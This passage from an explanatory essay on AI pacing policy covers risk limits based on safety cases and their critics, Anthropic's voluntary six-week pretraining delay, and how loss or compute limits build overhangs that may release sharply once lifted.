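
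A limit on the risk that assessors assign to each company would reward choices that other limits ignore. Companies could agree to use a safer training method that takes ten times as much compute, because it would lower their assessed risk. A company could keep advancing if it had a strong safety case, which is a structured argument that its system will not cause serious harm. Companies could not get around the limit by training more efficiently, because assessors would have to take the stronger model into account.

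The estimate is the weak point, because nobody can check a 1% chance of an unprecedented event against a long record of similar events. Lifland and colleagues admit that this subjectivity makes the system vulnerable to an incompetent or malicious government. Assessors who depend on a company for access or future work may also lean towards the answer the company wants.

In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) objects to relying on safety cases at present because nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable of great harm is safe. Assessors would have to rely on unprincipled judgements under heavy pressure to allow progress, and companies could carry on as before with official approval. A rule that blocks only dangerous deployments would also miss other dangers, such as the theft of a new training method from a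 company that never deployed the model.

The objection also applies to the milestone in Pachocki's proposal. A loss limit is a precise and reliable way to decide when to stop, but a poor guide to when to resume, because that depends on whether developers can understand and monitor the next models well enough. Stein-Perlman doubts that anyone will soon find strong evidence that resuming is safe, even if it is. Under commercial pressure, companies may settle for a milestone they can reach instead of one that would justify confidence.

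Anthropic has already tried something similar on its own. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out principles for legislation and lists steps the company has taken voluntarily. According to *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the principles include a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Anthropic's announcement that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted to reach a higher standard of security and alignment first. Amodei called the delay very substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

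Here one company set the standard, measured itself against it and will decide when the standard is met. The delay shows that a company will accept being held back for weeks by a limit of this kind, but some critics want a slowdown of years. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, calls the essay a step in the right direction but argues that reaching very low risk would take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks such a long slowdown would probably require an international agreement.

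### Overhang

Each of these limits can create an overhang, and Larsen and colleagues distinguish what builds up in each case. Under a loss limit, developers accumulate better training methods that they are not allowed to use in full. Under a cap on research compute, companies accumulate chips that they could move back to research. Under a deployment lag, they accumulate finished models that they are not yet allowed to deploy. Japan released a similar overhang, on a small scale, when it rearmed its *Mogami* cruisers after the naval treaties lapsed.

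Effective compute could jump sharply when a limit ends. Suppose a loss limit lasts a year, during which training efficiency triples and the compute available for the largest runs grows fivefold. A developer's next unrestricted run would have fifteen times the effective compute of its last one. If efficiency rose sixfold instead, it would have thirty times. Without the limit, developers would have spread that growth over several models and could have studied each before training the next.

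Suppose also that a dangerous capability is twelve months away without a limit. If developers work through the whole backlog in three months after a one-year limit, they reach the capability in month fifteen. The limit delays the capability by three months, but cuts the time for studying the intermediate models from twelve months to three. If working through the backlog takes nine months, the delay is nine months. A limit with a large overhang can therefore be a bad choice for people who expect most useful safety research to come from studying stronger models, but a good one for people who mainly need time to secure computer systems or negotiate a treaty.

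Larsen and colleagues accept that their own preferred cap also creates an overhang. They argue that an overhang makes a limit harmful only if the faster progress afterwards outweighs the extra time gained beforehand. Governments might also keep the limit permanently or lift it gradually, which would prevent the sudden acceleration. They still rate a loss limit below other proposals unless it comes with restrictions on finding better pretraining methods. Read literally, Pachocki's proposal would leave a smaller overhang than a cap on all capability, but only because it would stop less progress, since companies could keep improving models through post-training.

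Stein-Perlman expects that if China stole the unused methods, the slowdown would probably end suddenly, even though no signatory had violated the agreement. Raising a limit in small steps would keep a law-abiding developer from using a year's improvements in one run, but it would not restrain someone outside the agreement who had copied those improvements.
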